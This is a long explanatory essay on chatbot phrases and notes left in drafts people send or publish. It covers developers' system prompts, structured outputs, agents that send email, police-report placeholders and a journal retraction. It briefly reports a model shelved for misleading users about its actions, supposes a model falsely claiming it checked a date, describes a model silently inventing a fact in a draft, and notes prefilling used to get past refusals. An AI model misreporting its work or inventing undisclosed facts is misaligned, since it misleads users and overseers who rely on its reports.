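This list is the editors' impression. The page gives no number for any of the five and no explanation of how the editors decided which were the most common. Volunteers who clean up AI text probably have a good sense of what is in it, but they are also more likely to notice what they have learned to look for.

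The absence of "Certainly, here is" from the list doesn't show that openers have become rare, either, because the editors set aside the unambiguous signs of AI use before choosing the five. Text addressed to the user is among the signs covered by Wikipedia's rule on the speedy deletion of AI pages.

Only some of the five signs count as leftover text. The last two concern the draft's style. An edit summary is a short note explaining a change to other editors, so an AI-written one has an intended reader, although according to the advice page it may contain flourishes most people wouldn't bother with.

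Markdown is closer to the old "Regenerate response" label. It marks bold text with asterisks and headings with number signs, which a chat window turns into ordinary formatting. Wikipedia uses different markup, so the symbols stay visible when someone pastes them in. Text copied from Google's Gemini can carry an even more direct successor to the button label, highlighting that seems to come from the "Double-check response" feature. The page gives examples from as recently as October 2026. Because these traces are in the formatting, they can remain even if the user deletes every word the chatbot addressed to them.

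The third sign, disclaimers, has changed the most. The page divides them into overlapping periods:

| Period | What the disclaimer is about | Wording in a Wikipedia article |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Safety, controversy or possible confusion | "it's important to note that these caucuses operate outside the formal ANC structure" |
| 2024–25 | Information the chatbot couldn't find | "limited in the provided search results" |
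| Mid-2026 onward | How far to trust a claim or source | "should be treated as religious tradition rather than as an archaeological explanation" |

The middle row shows that once chatbots began searching the web, a reply might warn of sparse search results instead of mentioning a cutoff date. The example comes from an article about the mountain Studniční hora, whose readers could not know which search results were meant. The warning is followed by a guess about what animals the mountain "likely supports".

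The newest disclaimers are harder to classify. The sentence in the last row could belong in the draft, because a reader of an article about a temple might want to know that a miracle is a matter of tradition. A sentence in the article on Benjakitti Park in Bangkok fits less well. It says that some planting guidance "does not establish" that the park has a contamination problem, though nothing in the quoted passage had claimed that it did. That sounds like a caution to the user about how to use the source. A phrase search can't distinguish notes to the user from sentences meant for the article, and a person may not always be able to either.

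Some older phrases have very probably become less common. "Regenerate response" can't come from a new conversation if the button no longer has that label, and cutoff disclaimers make less sense from a chatbot that can look things up. The advice page also reports that emoji in front of headings have become rarer and that use of "delve" fell sharply in 2025. Only the claim about "delve" is backed by published word counts, and that word is part of the draft itself, so its decline isn't evidence about openers. No comparable count shows whether "Certainly, here is" and "As an AI language model" have become more or less common.

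A few signs would be easy to count because the page provides ready-made searches for them. These cover the link tags that chatbots add to web addresses, and dates with "XX" in place of the month and day, which models insert when they lack the date someone visited a source. But the searches only cover Wikipedia's current text, so they miss anything editors have already removed. The count might fall because chatbots were making the mistake less often or because volunteers were fixing it faster.

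The editors' most specific claim is that the newest disclaimers were almost unheard-of in AI text before July 2026, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Researchers could test this by counting the disclaimers in random samples of AI-assisted edits, including deleted ones, from before and after that month. They would first need another way to tell which edits had used AI, such as the editors' own disclosures, because choosing edits by their disclaimers would bias the counts.

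## Training and instructing models to write for the final reader

Developers can change the phrases a chatbot puts before and after a draft by training the model differently or by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Developers reveal little about their training data, but Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, posts many of its system prompts online, and OpenAI maintains a public document on how its models should behave. Both companies have acted against openers or closing offers. Judging by their published wording, they did so mostly because of how a reply feels to the user in the chat.

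### Anthropic's system prompts

The best-known rule against openers comes from a 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic told the model to answer without "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Certainly!", "Of course!" and "Sure!", and added that Claude "avoids starting responses with the word 'Certainly' in any way". Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* dates the published prompts to July 12, 2024. Willison (2024), a programmer who follows these prompts closely, read such rules as hints of annoying behavior that Anthropic had tried to correct.

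In the same prompt, Anthropic asked Claude for other things that can end up as leftover text. Claude had to ask whether the user wanted an explanation after it wrote code, offer to elaborate on its short answers, and warn that it might have invented any papers or books it cited. These instructions appear in Anthropic's *System prompts* and make sense in a conversation, especially the warning about citations. But a user who pasted the whole reply into a literature review would have published the warning too.

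Anthropic required Claude Haiku 3.5, one of its smaller models, to open with an explanation when a user asked it to defend a controversial position. The model had to say that it was about to construct the best hypothetical case and that the case didn't reflect its own views. A student who asked for a debate speech would have found that explanation above the first line of the speech.

By the fall of 2025, the rule about "Certainly" was gone from the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Those prompts included a reminder that the person Claude is talking to can see everything it writes, but none that somebody else might read it later.

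O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes many such rules as hotfixes, which a developer adds to correct a fault quickly and removes once post-training has fixed it. This probably explains why the rules come and go. When Anthropic released Claude 4.0, it dropped all the hotfixes from the Claude 3.7 prompt, and the new model still avoided at least one of the old mistakes, miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". Anthropic may have removed the rule about "Certainly" for the same reason, but its absence doesn't show how often newer models use the word.

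More generally, Anthropic now tries to steer its newest models through context instead of rules like "do not do this", and it has cut 80 percent of the system prompt for Claude Code, its programming agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code’s system prompt*.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a prompt dated November 9, 2026. The prompt has no rule about "Certainly" or about drafts meant for someone other than the user. The closest instruction is about length: "Disclaimers and caveats are brief, with most of the response on the main answer". Under this prompt, Claude should mention its knowledge cutoff only when relevant, and should note when answering legal questions that it isn't a lawyer.

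One current instruction seems almost certain to put text for the user below a draft. When someone asks for persuasive writing on a political, ethical or policy question, Anthropic wants Claude to end its response with opposing perspectives or disputes about the evidence. Someone who asks for a letter to the local paper in favor of a bus lane should also get some arguments against it. Those arguments are useful to the writer, but the letter would look strange if the paper printed them. The prompt has no instruction to separate them from the draft.

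Models still end replies with offers, too. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for two Claude models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found that the sentence about brief caveats was new. He also tried a request from the new prompt, for a child's birthday banner, and Fable 5.1 ended its reply by offering to add the boy's name or change the colors. Anthropic had just dropped some rules against inviting users to keep talking, but those rules were meant to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot.

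These prompts show only part of what Anthropic tells its models. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The published prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies' programs use to call the model. A seller whose script used Claude to write product names in 2024 would not have had the "Certainly" rule unless they added one themselves.

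### OpenAI's Model Spec and release notes

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a document called the Model Spec. It published the first version in May 2024 as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who prepare examples for reinforcement learning from human feedback, though OpenAI (2024) said it had not yet used the document in that form. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists that version's default behaviors, including "Support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use". In programmatic use, a program receives the model's output, as probably happened with the Amazon dresser whose name was an apology.

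The version of October 27, 2025, explains why this is difficult. Some developers build the model into software, so its output is "consumed by an application" and typically has to follow a precise format (OpenAI, 2025). But when a developer calls the model through the API, it can't tell whether there is a separate end user or what that person sees. The document defines "developer" and "user" but has no definition for a person who reads the text after the user has passed it on.

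OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Models should understand what users and developers intend, not just follow instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance because it wants replies to adapt to each user's preferences, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. A rule against particular openers would now fit awkwardly in the document. A model that follows the intent of "write an email to my landlord" should leave a chatbot opener out of the email anyway. However, OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow the new version.

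OpenAI's clearest action against closing offers was an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, announced in its *Model Release Notes* on March 16, 2026. The company said the update "reduces teaser-style phrasing in responses", and its first example was "If you want…". The newspaper Dawn had printed a closing offer beginning with those words four months earlier. The other examples, such as "You'll never believe…", sound like clickbait, and OpenAI presented the change as an improvement in tone. Users' irritation probably had more to do with the change than editors' embarrassment. The announcement gives no figure for how much rarer the phrases became, and it covers only one model.

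On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 to be more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers stayed the same.

### An email to a landlord

A model that writes something for the user to send has to identify who will read it, which words are for that reader, and what the user still needs to know. Developers who focus on removing leftover text can easily make the model worse at the last of these.

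Suppose that on Thursday, December 3, a tenant called Dana asks a chatbot to write to her landlord, Mr. Hale. She types that the bathroom ceiling is leaking, that it started a few days ago and that it's getting worse. One possible reply mixes notes for Dana into the email:

> Certainly! Here's a polite but firm email.
>
> Dear Mr. Hale,
>
> The bathroom ceiling has been leaking since Monday, November 30 (I've assumed this date, so change it if it's wrong), and the leak is getting worse. Could you send someone to look at it? You may want to attach photos here.
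>
> Kind regards,
> Dana

Another reply has a clean email, with a note underneath:

> Dear Mr. Hale,
>
> The bathroom ceiling has been leaking since Monday, November 30, and it's getting worse. Could you send someone to look at it?
>
> Kind regards,
> Dana
>
> ---
>
> Dana, I guessed Monday because you wrote "a few days ago", so the date may need correcting.

The last reply is the same clean email without the note. If Dana leaves out the note when copying from the other reply, Mr. Hale gets the same email either way.

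| Reply | Does the email contain notes for Dana? | Does Dana know the date is a guess? |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mixed into the email | Yes | Yes |
| Clean email with a separate note | No, unless she copies the note too | Yes |
| Clean email with a silently invented date | No | No |

The reply with the silent guess looks the most professional, and Dana can send it unchanged, but the date may matter. Suppose the leak began on Saturday and the neighbor downstairs complained on Sunday. If Dana later has to tell an insurer or a court when the damage started, her own email will contradict her, and she'll have to explain why she wrote "Monday".

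Dana knows roughly when the leak began, so she could catch the mistake. But people rereading an email tend to check the tone and spelling, and "Monday, November 30", which is more precise than anything she typed, looks like something the writer knew. With the notes mixed in, she would be much more likely to notice, and if she didn't, Mr. Hale would at least learn that the date was uncertain. He might also laugh at her, which would be unpleasant but easier to put right than a wrong date.

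Like an invented reference, the silent guess also leaves nothing for a phrase search to find.

In this case the model can avoid guessing by writing that the ceiling has been leaking "for the past few days", as Dana said, and then there is nothing to tell her. Guessing becomes tempting when the text has to include a fact the user left out, for example if Mr. Hale's repair form has a box for the date. A placeholder such as "[date]" would be safer there. People do send placeholders by mistake, but the recipient can see that something is missing and ask.

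An example in the new Model Spec addresses a similar problem. According to Infobae, a model helping someone compare job offers can use a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. The assumption can go in the comparison itself because the person who asked for it is also the reader. In the email about the leak, Dana has to see the assumption, but it can't appear in the text Mr. Hale reads.

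Asking a chatbot to "output only the email" has the same weakness. The instruction should remove the opener and the closing offer, but taken literally it also rules out the note about the date. A model that obeys it has to avoid guessing, leave a placeholder or guess without saying so. In a chat, Dana would do better to ask for the email, followed by a list of anything the model assumed. A program that expects only an email can't handle that list unless its developer has provided a separate field for it.

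Sometimes the user also needs protection from true statements. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an example in which a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai, and an old order shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to ask before adding a note about the allergy to the new order. It counts both ignoring the allergy and telling the restaurant without asking as bad responses. thezvi finds the choice of dish odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts, but agrees with the general point.

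The same could happen in Dana's email about the leak. Suppose she once told the chatbot about her dog, and the model adds that the dog keeps slipping on the wet floor. This detail makes the email more persuasive, but if her lease forbids pets, it also reveals to her landlord that she is breaking it. A check for leftover text would miss the problem because the sentence is accurate and addressed to the right reader.

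### Whether proofreading is the user's job

Artur Strzelecki, who searched Google Scholar for ChatGPT's phrases, holds that authors are fully responsible for what they publish. He has a good case, because the user chose to use a chatbot, usually has better information than the model, and puts their name on the result. Publishers apply the same principle when they refuse to list an AI as an author. Someone who doesn't read a page before sending it will also miss errors more serious than a chatbot's opener, including wrong doses and made-up references.

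But holding users responsible doesn't stop the mistakes. Many cash machines return the card before they hand over the money, because customers who got the money first tended to walk away without the card. Making that change didn't require anyone to decide that the card was the bank's responsibility. Leaving in an opener is an equally predictable slip, because the model puts unwanted words right next to wanted ones and the user then copies by hand, often in a hurry.

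The number of drafts also matters. ChatGPT received very roughly 630 million writing messages a day in June 2025. If one reply in ten went into something the user sent or published, and users overlooked leftover text in one in 10,000 of those, they would make 6,300 mistakes a day. Both fractions are guesses, but they show how leftover text could keep appearing even if users are almost always careful.

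Dawn's editor rightly accepted responsibility for the chatbot's closing offer in the car sales story, but the newspaper gained nothing from having that offer directly below the last paragraph. OpenAI can remove such offers for every user at once, whereas a newspaper can only remind its own staff to be careful.

A more serious objection is that cleaner drafts may make people less careful. Someone who has to delete the first and last lines must at least look at the page. If the reply is ready to send, they may send it unread. This seems likely to happen sometimes, though a glance at those lines wouldn't have caught the invented date in the middle of Dana's draft. It would be better to give users a specific reason to check. With a short note such as "I guessed the date", Dana knows exactly what to check. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes applies to every sentence and is easy to ignore.

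So it is reasonable to expect Dana to delete an obvious "Certainly", and to blame her a little if she doesn't. It is less reasonable to blame her for trusting a made-up date she had no reason to doubt. The developer is better placed to prevent that mistake, by training the model not to guess or to tell her when it has guessed.

### When the final reader is unclear

Who will read the result is unclear from many requests, especially when the user already has a text and wants it edited, translated or summarized. A user who pastes in a letter and asks for a translation may want to understand it or to forward it to someone else. A model can look for clues such as a greeting, a word limit or the name of a publication, but often there are none.

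The model usually doesn't have to identify the reader. Leaving out the opener makes the reply only slightly less polite if Dana is the only one who reads it, but if the model includes the opener and she forwards the text, her sister gets a sentence that makes no sense to her. So it is safer to start with the translation itself.

Warnings need different treatment, because leaving one out can do harm. If a phrase in the letter could mean either "by Friday" or "from Friday", Dana needs to know, even if she only wants to read the letter. The model should tell her below the translation, clearly separate from it, so that the translation is still usable on its own.

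The model can also ask the user, but developers' current instructions mostly discourage asking too early. In the November 2026 prompt, Anthropic says that Claude asks no more than one question per response and "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification". According to thezvi, OpenAI wants the model in the new Model Spec to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request where it can, and to seek clarification as needed. These defaults are sensible for a chat, because a wrong draft wastes a few seconds of the user's time and people who want an email rarely want to answer questions first.

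A clarifying question is worthwhile when the possible readers need completely different texts. "Write something about the leak" could mean an email to Mr. Hale, a notice for the neighbors or an insurance claim. Writing all three would produce two useless drafts, so asking Dana which one to write is quicker.

A model should also consider asking the user first when it is going to send the text itself. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives sending an email as an example of an action that can be difficult or impossible to reverse, and OpenAI wants the model to take extra care with such actions. If Dana gives an agent access to her email account, a note saying "I guessed the date" is little use after the email has gone to Mr. Hale. The agent should ask her first or leave the email in her drafts folder. Anthropic seems to have had similar choices in mind when it added an "acting_vs_clarifying" section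 to the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, jsynowiec sees that section as part of a shift from instructions about how Claude should talk to instructions about how it should use tools.

A model's questions don't work when nobody is there to answer, because an unchecked script will publish them like any other reply. A developer who expects incomplete data should tell the model what to return, such as an empty field or a fixed error code, when something is missing.

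### How to test whether a model writes for the right reader

Developers already have automated ways to check replies against written rules. To test whether a model follows the Model Spec, OpenAI has another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the model's response to a conversation using the Spec and a rubric that defines compliance. The grader gives a score from 1 to 7 and explains it. OpenAI repeats this five times, takes the median score and converts it into a yes-or-no verdict. People review disagreements in case the rubric, the grader or a human label was wrong.

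This method could test for leftover text, but only if the rubric is designed to find it. A grader given Dana's request and the chatbot's reply will probably judge the reply as Dana would, as human raters do when they score replies during post-training. It may accept a friendly opener. If the rubric requires only a clean email, the grader will also pass the date that the chatbot invented without saying so.

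A better test would use a few hundred realistic requests for emails, reviews, abstracts and news stories, each with a named final reader. Each request would have two versions, one complete and one missing a fact that the text needs. The testers would give each version to the model in three ways: as a plain request, with "output only the text" added, and with a sentence added about who will read the result. With 300 requests, each model would produce 1,800 replies.

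The scoring should then treat the two readers separately. One group of raters would see only the part of the reply that the user is expected to copy, and would mark any words not meant for the final reader. Another group would compare the draft with the request, list every fact the model had added, and check whether it had told the user about each one. A reply would pass only if it satisfied both groups. In the leak example, the clean email with a separate note would pass, and so would an email that said "for the past few days". The first group alone couldn't distinguish the honest reply from the silent guess, so training a model to satisfy only that group might produce more silent guesses.

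The number of replies limits how rare a mistake the test can detect. If a model makes a certain mistake with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ independent replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 300 replies contains leftover text, the true rate could be as high as about 1 percent. The testers would need about 3,000 clean replies in a row to show that it is below one in 1,000. Generating that many costs little, and an automated grader could do most of the reading if people checked a sample of its decisions.

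None of this would show what users do with the replies. To find out, researchers could ask people to complete a task that includes sending an email, and give each person a chatbot reply with a draft. They would randomly assign people to get the notes above the draft, below it or not at all. Counting the notes left in the sent emails would show which position is safer. Dawn's case suggests that text at the bottom is easy to miss, but one newspaper story is very little evidence.

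The researchers should also put a wrong date in some of the drafts, to see whether a note about it leads people to correct it. People who know they are in an experiment will probably read more carefully, so error rates outside the experiment are likely to be higher. The experiment would also have to be large. If one person in 200 copies a note by accident, a study with 1,000 participants would find only about five cases, too few to compare the different positions.

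## Products that keep the draft apart from the conversation

Even if a model writes a clean email to Dana's landlord and puts its note about the guessed date underneath, Dana can still copy both. Software can separate them for her only if the reply marks where the draft begins and ends in a form a program can read. Developers have four main ways to get such a reply.

### Tags and named fields

The simplest way is to tell the model to put the draft between two tags. The program then keeps only what is between them.

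```
Certainly! Here's the email.
<email>
Dear Mr. Hale,
The bathroom ceiling has been leaking since Monday, November 30.
</email>
I guessed Monday, so please check the date.
```

The program can discard the first line and show Dana the last one elsewhere on the screen. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends tags as one way to remove introductory text. Because tags are only an instruction, they work with almost any model, but nothing enforces them. The model may leave out the closing tag or write its note inside the tags. And if the program uses the whole reply when it can't find the tags, the first line will appear in the draft again.

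The same guide offers a plainer instruction, "Respond directly without preamble", and advises developers to remove any opener that still appears. The guide covers Anthropic's newest models, so the company evidently still expects them to begin an occasional reply with "Here is".

Named fields are stricter. The developer writes a schema listing the fields the reply must contain, and the model has to fill them in.

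```
{
  "email": "Dear Mr. Hale, The bathroom ceiling has been leaking since Monday, November 30.",
  "note_to_user": "I guessed Monday, so please check the date."
}
```

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the company's API turns the schema into a grammar and uses it to constrain what the model can write. In the usual form of this method, the software works out the set $A_t$ of tokens that the grammar allows at each position, discards all the others, and rescales the model's probabilities:

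$$\pi'(y_t) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in A_t} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})} \quad \text{if } y_t \in A_t, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the model would start its reply with "Certainly" 60 percent of the time and with an opening brace 1 percent of the time. If the grammar allows only the brace, its probability rises to 100 percent. But after the quotation mark that opens the email field, the grammar allows almost every token, so the model can still write "Certainly! Here's a polite but firm email" there.

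A developer can make this less likely by requiring a field to match a pattern, which Anthropic allows in a schema. The pattern could require the email to begin with "Dear", which would keep out a chatbot's opening remark but not a note halfway down. Banning particular phrases is awkward because Anthropic doesn't support the kind of pattern programmers normally use to exclude text.

A refusal can also break the schema. Anthropic warns that a refusal takes precedence over the schema, although the API still reports that the request succeeded. A script like the one that probably named the Amazon dresser would have to check why the model stopped before using the text. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field, which in an example from Willison contains "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." A script that reads only the product name would then find nothing to publish. OpenAI introduced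 this field in August 2024, seven months after the dresser was in the news. It covers requests that the model declines on safety grounds, so a model that lacks a fact could still put its apology in the name field.

### Starting the reply and calling a tool

A developer can also write the first words of the reply, a technique called prefilling. If the program supplies "Dear Mr. Hale," as though the model had already written it, the model continues with something like "The bathroom ceiling has been leaking", and an opener no longer fits. Prefilling makes sense given Lin and colleagues' finding that post-training has most of its influence on the first few tokens.

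Some developers began the model's reply themselves with the opener "Here is the requested summary:" and the model continued with the summary. The API returned only the continuation, so the opener did not appear in the output.

Prefilling doesn't stop the model from ending with an offer. It also removes the natural place for the model to decline or ask a question, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers used it to get around refusals they considered unnecessary. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* used to recommend the technique for skipping preambles. The company has since dropped prefilling, starting with the Claude 4.6 models, saying that newer models follow instructions well enough that most uses of it are unnecessary.

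The fourth method is a tool call, in which the model asks a program to do something and supplies the details in separate fields.

```
send_email(
  to: "Mr. Hale",
  subject: "Leak in the bathroom ceiling",
  body: "Dear Mr. Hale, The bathroom ceiling has been leaking since Monday, November 30."
)
```

The model's comments to Dana go outside the tool call, though the body can still contain a note, as the email field could. The model may also skip the tool and write the email as an ordinary reply. Developers could once prevent this by forcing a tool call, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists forced tool calls among the requests that now produce an error.

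| Method | Status on Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Tags around the draft | Available, but only as an instruction |
| Named fields | Supported, except for organizations that manage their own encryption keys |
| Starting the reply | Returns an error |
| Tool call | Supported, but forcing one returns an error |

OpenAI advises developers to use tool calls to connect the model to other parts of a system, and named fields to structure its reply to the user. Dana's email could be written in a tool call if the program sends it, or in a named field if the program shows it to her.

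A program can use the schema to confirm that the body field exists and contains text, but not that every sentence in it is meant for Mr. Hale. To check that, the developer needs a person, a second model, or at least a search for the usual chatbot phrases.

Agents make the sorting harder because developers often want them to send messages while they work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends asking for a short preamble in longer tasks, since users notice how long they wait before anything appears. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests asking for progress updates, because that model can work for minutes without sending the user any text. Both suggestions are reasonable in a chat window, but in a publishing script the same instruction would generate more working notes like the ones in the Space Daily article. OpenAI tells developers to verify that their applications handle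 preambles correctly.

### Separate panes and copy buttons

Chat products also separate the draft from the conversation on screen. In June 2024, Anthropic introduced artifacts, which open in a pane beside the conversation with Claude. OpenAI followed in October with canvas, a similar pane for ChatGPT where users could edit a draft.

OpenAI has since replaced canvas with writing blocks, which are boxes for drafts inside the chat. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI announced them on December 20, 2025. A few days later, Gülen (2025), in *ChatGPT evolves into an office suite with new formatting blocks*, reported that ChatGPT had previously answered a request for an email with standard text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI removed canvas from the GPT-5.5 models on May 28, 2026, though paying users could keep it for a while by choosing an older model. On June 8, OpenAI added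 a full-screen editor to writing blocks for essays, reports and other long documents.

Each block has its own Copy button, so Dana can copy the email without the opener above it or the note about the date below it. But OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may" put a draft in a block. Users have to notice whether it did, and they can still select the whole reply out of habit. The model could also still write a note inside the block.

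Since February 13, 2026, the "select all" keyboard shortcut on ChatGPT's website has selected only the conversation, not the interface around it. OpenAI described this as a way to get cleaner transcripts. It should also keep button labels such as "Regenerate response" out of text copied that way, but a reply's opening line is still copied because it is part of the conversation.

Nobody seems to have published evidence that any of these designs reduces copying errors. The release notes give no figures, and a fall in known cases wouldn't show that the designs helped, because the models' wording changed over the same period. OpenAI could count how often people use a block's Copy button and how often they select text that extends beyond the block. But it wouldn't know how many people deleted the extra lines without seeing what they sent.

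Making the draft so easy to copy can also lead users to miss the notes around it. The email block has an "Open in email" button. If Dana clicks it as soon as the draft appears, she may never read the sentence underneath about the date. It might be safer for her to see that note inside the box, next to the button, as long as the button doesn't copy it.

Email programs with a built-in assistant, such as Gmail and Outlook, can put the draft straight into the message window, so there is no surrounding reply to copy by mistake. This can also leave no obvious place for a note to the user, so the product's designers have to provide one.

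Since June 2026, paying ChatGPT users who have connected Gmail or Outlook can send a draft without leaving the chat. Digital Trends' *You can now send emails directly from ChatGPT on the web* presents this as skipping an extra step. Leftover text got in when people pasted the draft into another window, but pasting also gave them a second look at the email. OpenAI advises users to review the recipients and the message before sending.

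### Placeholders left in police reports on purpose

Axon, the dominant seller of police body cameras in the United States, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its product Draft One leaves text meant for the user inside the draft so that the user has to deal with it.

ACLU (2024), a critique from the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how the software works. An officer picks a body camera video, and the software transcribes the audio. OpenAI's GPT-4 then turns the transcript into a first-person police report, which the officer can edit before swearing that it is true. The model doesn't receive the video images, so it has no information about anything nobody said aloud, such as the color of a car or the position of a knife.

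Axon says each report includes several "[insert]" statements that officers must fill in before they can copy the text or submit the report. According to Police Magazine, Axon described a less strict rule at the launch, when it said officers had to edit each placeholder but could do so "by either adding more information or removing the placeholder". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital rights group, is more critical of this option, saying the placeholders "can be quickly deleted".

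An officer in a hurry may be able to clear the brackets without supplying the missing facts. The lock on copying is still an improvement on an ordinary chatbot, where nothing checks for placeholders and a job applicant can send a letter signed "[Your Name]". Brackets are one of the few kinds of leftover text that software can find almost every time.

The brackets mark missing information, so they don't flag the model's errors. The ACLU cites customer reports, gathered by the trade publication IPVM, that Draft One does worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and loud surroundings. If the software transcribes a witness incorrectly, the report will contain a fluent but false sentence with no bracket near it. An officer who jumps from one bracket to the next could miss it, much as Dana could miss the wrong date.

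Axon could test this by planting errors in practice reports, some with brackets and some without, and counting how many the officers correct. It doesn't appear to have published such a test, and the available evidence is mostly testimony. The police chief in Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, that he had seen no problems. His department began with minor incidents and now uses Draft One for everything, after prosecutors said they were impressed with the reports. Their praise is encouraging, but they weren't at the scene, so they would be just as impressed by a report with an error nobody had detected.

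Police departments also disagree about how much to trust it. In Fortune (2024), a captain in Oklahoma City said officers used it only for minor incidents that didn't involve an arrest, after prosecutors there advised caution. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had no such limit.

EFF's main criticism is that police chiefs and independent researchers have "no meaningful way to audit Draft One usage" afterward, and it concluded that Axon designed the product that way. Axon says the product is auditable and that it logs each use with an event history, which includes when the officer generated a draft. It also says nobody can submit a report without reviewing it, filling in the missing information and signing off on its accuracy.

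These positions concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A log can show that an officer generated a draft at 9:40 and signed the report at 9:52, but an auditor would need both the model's original text and the submitted version to tell whether the officer filled in the brackets or just deleted them. EFF found that police in Lafayette couldn't even identify the reports written with Draft One, because the department didn't require a disclosure at the bottom. A sergeant in Frederick told Axon that police there could identify them when the automatic disclosure was turned on.

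### When the agent sends the message

All these designs assume that the user looks at the draft before anyone else does. An agent with access to an email account can send the draft directly, so the recipient may be the first person to see it.

OpenAI launched agents of this kind, called Dots, on September 29, 2026, starting with subscribers to its Pro and Business Premium plans. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* gives the example of a Dot that found its tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The Dot prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved it.

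Nobody copied text in that case, so a note from the model could reach the publication only if the model wrote it into the invoice or the email. If that happened and the tester approved without reading, there would be no later chance to catch it. A good approval screen therefore has to show the exact text that will go out, with the model's notes beside it, because a question such as "Send the invoice?" gives the tester nothing to check.

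Users can also loosen the approval step. OpenAI lets them choose whether ChatGPT always asks before using a connected app, asks before making changes, or asks only before important ones. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that users can also write their own rules, but that changing passwords and permanently deleting data always require consent. Sending ordinary email isn't among its examples of actions that always require consent. Someone who approves 30 harmless messages in a row will be tempted to stop reading them or to turn the questions off.

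Notes to the user then need a separate channel. Dots can message their owners with progress, questions and decisions, in ChatGPT or at work in Slack. Since October 28, some users have also been able to exchange texts with their Dot, which can't text anyone else. This restriction helps because anything the model writes in a text, including "Certainly", can reach only the person it was written for.

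Removing the ability to send is safer still. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports that when a Dot looks for useful work in the background, it has read-only access and can't send messages. If it writes a sentence addressed to the wrong reader in that mode, it can't send it.

If an agent can send email, a developer could give its email tool a separate field for notes to the user and have the program send the message only if that field is empty. Otherwise, the program would save the draft and pass the note to the user. Dana would get a question about Monday before Mr. Hale got the email. The rule would fail if the model added a trivial note to every message, because Dana would have to approve them all. It would also fail if the model guessed the date and left the field blank.

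It also depends on the model reporting honestly what it did. Business Standard reported that OpenAI shelved a more powerful model the day before launching Dots because the model had shown a high willingness to mislead users about its actions. A model like that could leave the notes field empty, or write "I checked the date" there when it hadn't.

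## Whether removing leftover text hides undeclared AI use

Keeping chatbot text out of a document also removes a clue that someone used a chatbot. A journal editor who finds "Certainly, here is" in an introduction has a reason to wonder what else the authors didn't read. If developers keep such phrases out of their models' drafts, some undeclared AI use that would have been noticed will stay hidden. How much that matters depends on how much undeclared use the phrases were exposing and whether other evidence can expose it instead.

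### The reference list in *PLOS ONE*

In March 2024 *PLOS ONE* published a paper comparing traditional teaching with blended learning, which mixes online and classroom work. According to Glynn, a stray "regenerate response" in the paper prompted a check of the whole reference list. The journal couldn't verify 18 of the 76 references, and 6 more appeared to contain errors, so nearly a third of the list was unreliable.

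The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2024), reports that when the editors asked about this, the authors said they had used only one AI tool, Grammarly, to improve the language. That is hard to reconcile with the ChatGPT button label left in the text. They supplied replacement references, but several didn't appear to support the statements they were cited for. Authors who had read a real source and only garbled its title could normally have identified it.

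The editors also had concerns that had little to do with chatbots. The article reported ethics approval from Soochow University but none from Pakistan, where the study took place. The authors then sent approval documents dated January 2023, but a checklist published with the article gave June 2022 as the start of recruitment. The first author said the checklist was wrong and recruitment had started in January 2023, but the journal couldn't get the institutional information it needed to settle the question. It also had doubts about the authorship. The journal retracted the paper on April 18, within seven weeks of publication. Two of the six authors agreed with the decision and three did not.

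The notice lists both the phrase and the bad references but not which the editors noticed first, so Glynn's account is the only source for the order of events. The references could also have exposed the paper without the phrase. Someone who looked up five of the 76 at random would have had about a three-in-four chance of picking at least one of the 18 bad ones. But apparently nobody did that before publication, and the leftover button label gave people a reason to start checking.

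### Wikipedia's rule on speedy deletion

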